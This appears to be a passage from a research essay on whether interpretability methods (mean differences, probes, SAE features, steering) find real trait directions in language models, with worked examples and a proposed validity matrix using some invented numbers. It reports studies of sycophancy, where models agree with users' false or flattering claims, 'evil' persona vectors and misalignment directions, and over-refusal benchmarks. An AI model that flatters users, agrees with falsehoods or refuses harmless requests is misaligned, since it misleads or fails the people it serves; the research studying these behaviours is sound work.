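A model that agrees with every claim will also agree with flattering false ones, so a direction for general agreement could be mistaken for a direction for sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this in Llama-3-8B by presenting both sides of 25 topics. On seven of them, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took an average of 93 per cent of the time. On well-known facts, it agreed that the Earth is round and rejected the claim that it is flat.

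Buchan steered a model with the mean difference between its layer 8 activations on disagreeing and agreeing answers. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89 per cent. Agreement with correct facts, which a sycophancy direction should not change, started at a similar level and fell by 14 per cent. When the prompt was neutral instead of telling the model to answer as a friend, weaker steering cut agreement with correct facts from 100 to 70 per cent.

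The gap between 89 and 14 per cent could mean that the model treats the two kinds of agreement differently, but a uniform push towards "no" could also produce much of it. Buchan rejects the second explanation because both kinds of agreement started near 100 per cent. However, rates that high can hide large differences in log-odds. If the model agrees with one statement with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.9999, 20 trials will hardly distinguish them. Lowering the log-odds of "yes" by 5 takes the first probability down to 0.11 and the second only to 0.985.

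Buchan also compared the principal components of the activations before sycophantic and before factual agreement. The similarity between the two subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.153. Random splits of the same activations reached only 0.317, so the separation is smaller than 0.153 alone suggests, but 0.153 is still about eight standard deviations below the random splits. No other separation in these studies has a random-split baseline. This baseline controls for noise but not for topic. The sycophantic group consists mostly of preferences about pets, drinks and seasons, and the factual group of facts about the Earth and vaccines, while random splits mix the two. Comparing sycophantic agreement about cats and tea with sycophantic agreement about cities and seasons would show how much separation a change of topic produces.

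The steering direction projected almost equally onto both subspaces. Even if the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately, the mean difference between agreeing and disagreeing doesn't distinguish them.

### Which claim the evidence allows

The strongest evidence for a shared component comes from the Gemma models, where factual and opinion sycophancy have a cosine of 0.84 and the three motives have cosines above 0.6. Stock apologies and the common neutral persona could explain some of that similarity. The main evidence for several traits comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where the factual and opinion directions are unrelated and transfer poorly. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different models, but neither shows that language models in general have one sycophancy direction, or two.

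The more serious rival explanation is that the shared component could be a general tendency to agree. Buchan's direction lowers agreement with true statements, and Yang's pushes models towards the answer "Agree". The high cosines don't rule this out, because a general tendency to agree would also produce them. The evidence lacks discriminant validity, with honest agreement as the comparison trait. Yang and colleagues' benchmark for giving in already allows this comparison, because it includes cases where the user's objection is correct and the model should change its answer. If the direction for yielding to a wrong objection also appears when the model accepts a right one, it is a direction for yielding in general and should not be called sycophancy.

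## What disagreement between methods shows, and whether agreement is required

In the seven cases, the directions compared ranged from nearly identical to orthogonal. Two collections of opinion questions gave almost the same sycophancy direction, and mean differences and probes agreed closely on compassion. Single SAE features matched mean differences only loosely. Truth directions changed with negation, vectors for evil changed with the format of the text, and emotion vectors changed when faces replaced stories. The mean difference and the principal component for formality were far apart, and directions that changed how a model described its appetite for risk did not change its gambling. Methods that agreed closely usually shared an estimator or a kind of data, but the angle alone was not enough to determine why others disagreed.

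### Six causes of disagreement and how to test for them

| Possible cause | Test | Where it may have arisen |
|---|---|---|
| The method is unreliable | Repeat it with new examples or another random seed | SAEs from different seeds; an evil vector from about 14 dialogues |
| The estimators have different targets | Correct for the covariance of the activations | Probes and mean differences for truth |
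| Different directions have the same effect | Compare effects on next-token scores and on individual answers, as well as on the average | Formality; mentioning a hint |
| The trait occupies a subspace | Compare subspaces, with unrelated traits as a baseline | Split SAE features for sentiment; emotions in stories and faces |
| One word covers two traits | Steer with each direction and look for separate effects | Self-described and actual risk-taking; factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama |
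| Style, format or another confound differs | Keep the trait and change the data | Evil in chat and in code; truth and negation |

Each method should be repeated before any other comparison, because noise lowers the measured agreement in all of them. A vector's reliability is its cosine with a repeat of itself. Dividing the cosine between two vectors by the square root of the product of their reliabilities roughly removes the effect of noise, as in the estimate for the evil vectors. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, a measured cosine of 0.4 becomes about 0.6. This corrects only for random errors that differ between the two samples.

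The three politeness researchers could work through the table in the same way. Suppose their vectors repeat almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the wide angles. The probe is 60 degrees from the mean difference, but multiplying it by the covariance raises the cosine from 0.50 to 0.96, so the difference between estimators explains that angle. The SAE feature is 80 degrees from the mean difference. Eight features for apologies, thanks and the like together contain 55 per cent of the mean difference's squared length, compared with 6 per cent for an unrelated trait's vector, so the splitting of politeness across features explains much of the remaining disagreement. In this invented example, the wide angles would not be evidence against politeness being a real trait.

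The covariance correction needs a baseline too. Suppose one axis of the activations has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1. A vector with equal weight on all 100 axes has a cosine of 0.1 with the noisy axis, but multiplying it by the covariance raises that to 0.995. Two unrelated vectors could become nearly parallel, so a researcher should check that the correction does not also bring the politeness probe close to the mean difference for an unrelated trait such as verbosity. Correcting is still better than relying on the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the covariance-weighted cosine always explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1 per cent.

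When two vectors at a wide angle both steer a trait, a small shared component may be responsible. Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this by removing one vector from the other. If the steering effect survives, the vectors probably work through different mechanisms. The next step is to compare their effects on other behaviours, which should be similar if the vectors represent one trait and differ somewhere if they represent two, as they did for the risk-taking vectors.

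Disagreement between methods can have several causes at once, and when a trait occupies a subspace, the disagreement this produces can look like the effect of a confound. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, point out that probes trained on different datasets may each recover whichever part of a larger representation is most prominent in their data. Each probe would then be right but incomplete. To tell this from a confound, a researcher has to ask whether the part that changes with the data belongs to the trait, as wounded pride may belong to evil but a preference for answering in code does not.

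### What different philosophical positions ask for

A robustness realist, who follows Wimsatt, wants independent methods to agree before accepting a trait as real. The realist need not reject a trait as soon as two methods find directions separated by a wide angle, because Wimsatt's procedure includes explaining the cases in which agreement fails. The realist could accept politeness in the example above, but would doubt a trait whose directions stayed far apart after all these tests.

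The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in the early 1980s that experimenters may believe in electrons because they can use them. Physicists spray electrons at a target to study something else, and they build their equipment expecting the electrons to behave in known ways. Hacking held that using a thing as a tool in this way commits experimenters to its existence, but experimenting on it does not. By his standard, successful steering alone wouldn't show that a trait direction is real when other methods disagree. Steering with an evil vector to see whether the model becomes evil is an experiment on the vector. Chen and colleagues came closer to Hacking's standard when they used persona vectors to pick out the training data that would change a model's character. Hacking did not reject agreement between methods either, since Eronen lists his 1983 book among the works that reason from independent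 methods.

Successful steering is also not enough to show that a trait direction is real. Many different vectors can make a model more formal, and if success were enough, each would count as a real formality direction. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that steering identifies a control handle but does not show that the model represents the concept. To show that, they want the vector to work on other kinds of data, affect little besides the concept, and ideally combine with the model's other computations as a real internal variable would.

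On a structural view, what is real about a trait is a subspace or the trait's relations to other traits, and a single vector is just one way of describing it. Joshi and colleagues trace this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that the relations in scientific theories outlast the entities. They compare learned features to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry with different numbers. Similarly, two SAEs with no features in common can describe the same subspace.

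Some evidence suggests that relations between traits are stable. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring out traits in three base models, then looked among 19 traits for groups that rose and fell together. Three groups appeared in all three models, and the patterns for matching groups had cosines of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the 95th percentile of random data. The researchers had first subtracted each method's average effect, which removes one obvious source of spurious similarity. However, these patterns describe behaviour, and a model could show them without having corresponding directions.

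A matching pattern can also be weak evidence that two methods measure the same thing. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored posts on 26 psychological scales with two text-analysis tools. For a single scale, the two tools' scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 across posts. But the two 26-number profiles of a single post had an average correlation of 0.71, which the paper interprets as the same constructs with different calibrations. If calibration means a different scale or starting point, it can't explain the 0.06, because neither affects a correlation. The 0.71 more probably arises because some scales run high and others low for nearly every post, whichever tool does the scoring. Two tools could produce the same average profile even if their scores didn't match at all on which posts are anxious.

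Pragmatists judge a direction by its usefulness. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a useful decomposition of the activations, without claiming that they are a complete list of the features the model really uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen test tasks. A pragmatist can accept a wide angle between the directions that two methods find, since a probe may be the better deception detector and a mean difference the better steering vector. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Agreement between methods is therefore also useful to a pragmatist who plans to rely on a direction, as a sign that it will keep working on new data.

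Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they want to know and to describe which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. How much a researcher has to pin down depends on the task. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge needs the individual element. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish agreement between methods from recovery of the truth. Researchers can find out whether SAEs and probes converge on equivalent features without knowing whether those features are the model's own variables, and the paper suggests that agreement is arguably easier to establish.

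### Personas and what we talk to

These positions affect the work of philosophers who build on trait directions. In 2025 David Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, Chalmers looked for something that really processes the inputs and produces the outputs, persists through a conversation, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually has those beliefs and desires, and forms a unified system. He favoured a "thread", a series of model runs that carry on one conversation in turn, even when a company switches models partway through. He thought personas were less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified.

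Beckmann and Butlin take personas more seriously as candidates for minds. On one view they defend as plausible, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that turns from helpful to evil contains two minds in succession. On another, the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce the persona's behaviour, wherever it appears. Both views rest on persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin regard each vector as a gateway to a broad range of behaviour, and suggest that the vectors together form a space with a few stable regions. As evidence, they cite Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and found that only 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama explained 70 per cent of the variation among the roles.

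They place a persona in a region because activations fluctuate from one token to the next. This makes single vectors less important and agreement about regions more important. Their evidence for an evil region includes the finding that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice develop similar misalignment directions. But Li and colleagues found much less similarity when the same medical advice was written as code. If a region's boundaries depended on the researcher's choice of data, the number of minds in a conversation would also depend on that choice.

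Beckmann and Butlin also edited a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had started to talk as if it were conscious. They changed only what the model had stored from its own earlier turns, shifting it by about 15 per cent along an axis between the assistant and other roles. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. This test of the axis used one conversation with one model, and it doesn't show whether another method would find the same axis.

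### Whether agreement is necessary

Requiring agreement makes sense if no single method is reliable enough, and methods for finding directions are unreliable in one particular way: they nearly always return something. Any two sets of texts have a mean difference. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed that probes can learn labels assigned at random. An SAE trained on a model with random weights can also produce features with plausible descriptions. Suppose a method returns a convincing direction for 95 per cent of real traits and 90 per cent of unreal ones. If a trait has a 0.1 probability of being real before the test, a positive result raises that only to 0.105. Eronen's exception for one extremely reliable method would not cover a method like that.

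Methods that measure different things need not find the same direction. A probe and a mean difference can be 79 degrees apart when both are correct, so requiring a high plain cosine between them would reject good evidence. When a formula connects two methods, their answers can be required to agree after conversion, for example after multiplying the probe by the covariance. No such formula connects a mean difference to a single SAE feature, because the feature depends on the dictionary it belongs to.

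Another objection to requiring agreement is that only one method may be able to detect some real things. Eronen's example is the felt quality of experience, which most philosophers of mind accept as real although nobody has several independent ways of measuring it. The same could be true of some traits in language models. An SAE might find a trait that nobody has thought of, which prompts that contrast two traits cannot do. The right prompts could also bring out a rare trait for which an SAE trained on ordinary text may have no unit.

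When a method misses many real traits, its failure to find a match is only weak evidence that a trait isn't real. Suppose a real feature has a 0.4 probability of reappearing in a second SAE, a meaningless one has a 0.1 probability, and the two kinds are equally common. Finding a match then raises the probability that a feature is real from 0.5 to 0.8, but finding none lowers it only to 0.4.

The defender can still say, correctly, that a trait can be real before anyone has good reason to believe in it. Barlow and Levick's three retinal cells were real when nobody had good grounds to call them a separate type. But before believing in a trait, researchers need a test that could have gone against it and that doesn't share the first method's likely errors, which is a weaker requirement than agreement in direction. The test could use another estimator, matched data, a comparison with a neighbouring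 trait, or an intervention at another point in the model. Researchers could also try the method on models deliberately trained to have a known trait, to measure how often it misses real traits and how often it reports traits that aren't there. A method with a good record in such trials might eventually deserve Eronen's exception.

### Whether agreement is sufficient

Two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions will almost never have a cosine of 0.9, so agreement at that level needs an explanation, and the trait is only one possible explanation. The methods may all have used the same prompts, in which polite sentences were longer than rude ones, or the same labels, with the same mistakes. The same language model may have chosen the examples and then graded the steering. Sometimes the agreement follows from algebra alone, as it does between a mean difference and a suitably weighted sum of all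 SAE features.

A model used as a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), Qwen3.5 rated documents five times on three scales, including concern about safety and concern about rights. The five runs had an agreement coefficient of 0.994 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Using the median of the runs instead of their average changed the scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 5. As the paper puts it, "consistency is not validity", since five runs of one model share any misunderstanding the model has of the documents.

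A realist can answer that methods sharing a judge were never independent, so their agreement was never robust. Eronen says something similar about phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. The methods for detecting it either shared unsupported assumptions or had other flaws. This defence preserves the principle, but chemists at the time could not have used it to reject phlogiston because they did not know which assumptions were false. For trait directions, researchers can at least list what the methods share and change one item at a time.

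Even if independent methods agree on a direction, it might represent something broader than the trait it is named after. Ten methods could all find Buchan's direction, which lowers both sycophancy and agreement with true statements. Only Campbell and Fiske's comparison with other traits would reveal that the name was too narrow.

### Fifty-six benchmarks as a model

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to tests of whole models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as refusal and bias. Benchmark developers often describe loosely what their benchmarks measure, so the team gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label. It then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. The team removed eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended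 heavily on output format, leaving 48.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, but reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two labels as within each, so those labels passed the convergent test but failed the discriminant one. Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test, with correlations near or below zero for some pairs that shared a refusal or bias label. The team does not conclude that these benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

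The method of measurement strongly affected how well scores agreed. Scores for race and gender bias from one benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias from two benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also used a regression to predict how well pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks agreed. When they sorted formats into three categories, the coefficient for sharing a format was about twice the coefficient for sharing a concept (0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and -0.058 for concept. If most of the judge-scored benchmarks in this group were about refusal, the regression can't fully separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the concept. But one refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers grouped with other multiple-choice tests, which suggests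 that the format matters.

Desai and colleagues treat refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones as an exception that separates well. Models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, and a statistical model with two abilities predicted individual answers much better than a model with one. But a single tendency to refuse would also produce the negative correlation, since it helps with harmful requests and hurts with harmless ones. The one-ability model could not represent such a tendency because it assumes that higher ability means better scores on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for two other safety concepts for that reason. Unless they also did so here, the result is compatible with one trait. Similarly, a cosine near -1 between two directions indicates a single axis.

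Their test for mislabelled benchmarks would transfer easily to directions. For a vector $v$, it would compare the average size of its cosines with vectors for another trait and with other vectors for its own:

$$T = \overline{\lvert\cos(v, \text{other trait})\rvert} - \overline{\lvert\cos(v, \text{own trait})\rvert}$$

A clearly positive $T$ suggests that $v$ has the wrong label. Desai and colleagues found this for the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark. The score's ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must answer who is strong. A model that reasons badly may answer wrongly without being biased.

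### A matrix for directions

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have filled in a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for trait directions. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for scores computed from a model's text outputs, and its methods include paraphrased prompts, longer conversations and translation.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) covers 388 personality traits and builds up to five directions for each, subtracting the activations for a character low in the trait from those for a character high in it. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, against 0.003 for randomly chosen pairs of different traits. For traits with five directions, one direction had a median correlation of 0.747 with the average of the other four. That is close to the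 0.71 one would expect if each pair of characters added its own unrelated noise to a common direction. However, the same estimator produced every direction, so these results don't show agreement between independent methods. Random pairs of traits are also an easy comparison, and their median could be near zero because positive and negative correlations balance. Similar traits, such as warmth and kindness, would be a harder test.

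Xie compared two estimators, SAE features and mean differences, for eight languages and reported most of the matrix of cosines. The SAE feature and the mean difference for the same language have an average cosine of 0.41. Mean differences for different languages usually have cosines above 0.45, while most SAE features are nearly perpendicular to one another. The mean differences therefore resemble each other at least as much as they resemble the SAE features for their own languages, as they did for capitals and lower case. The missing entries are cosines between the SAE feature for one language and the mean difference for another, such as the SAE feature for German and the mean difference for Italian.

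A fuller design could use five traits, some of them closely related, such as giving in to a wrong objection, conceding to a right one, flattery, politeness and cheerfulness. It could find each trait with three estimators (a mean difference, a small group of SAE features and an optimised steering vector) on two kinds of data, multiple-choice questions and open-ended replies. Different judges should label the two kinds of data. An ordinary probe would add little, since multiplying its weights by the data covariance gives something close to the mean difference. Treating each combination of estimator and data type as a method would give 30 vectors and 435 pairwise cosines. Of these, 75 compare the same trait across methods, 60 compare different traits within one method, and 300 compare different traits across methods. Building each vector twice from separate halves of the data would measure its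 reliability.

The table shows part of such a matrix, with invented numbers throughout. Method A is a mean difference from multiple-choice questions, and method B is an optimised vector from open-ended replies. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | A: gives in | A: concedes | A: polite | B: gives in | B: concedes | B: polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives in | (0.95) | | | | | |
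| A: concedes | 0.70 | (0.93) | | | | |
| A: polite | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.94) | | | |
| B: gives in | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.08 | (0.70) | | |
| B: concedes | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.66 | (0.72) | |
| B: polite | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.22 | (0.75) |

Politeness passes because its cosine of 0.45 across methods is higher than any cosine between politeness and another trait. Correcting for noise raises the 0.45 to about 0.54. Giving in has almost the same cosine across methods, 0.40, which a study of that trait alone would report as 25 standard deviations above chance. But A's vector for giving in is nearly as close to B's vector for conceding (0.37), so $T$ is -0.03. Both methods seem to have found a general tendency to yield, and neither distinguishes giving in to a wrong objection from accepting a right one.

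Researchers would need the same table for scores, using the weighted cosine, and a table of how steering with each of the 30 vectors changes all five traits. Vectors that fail the test of direction might still pass the test of effect. If the two yielding vectors from one method changed different behaviours, the model would distinguish the traits in a way that the cosines don't show. Writing the data would probably be the largest task, but it would not be expensive, judging by what Scherbakov and colleagues paid for their stories.
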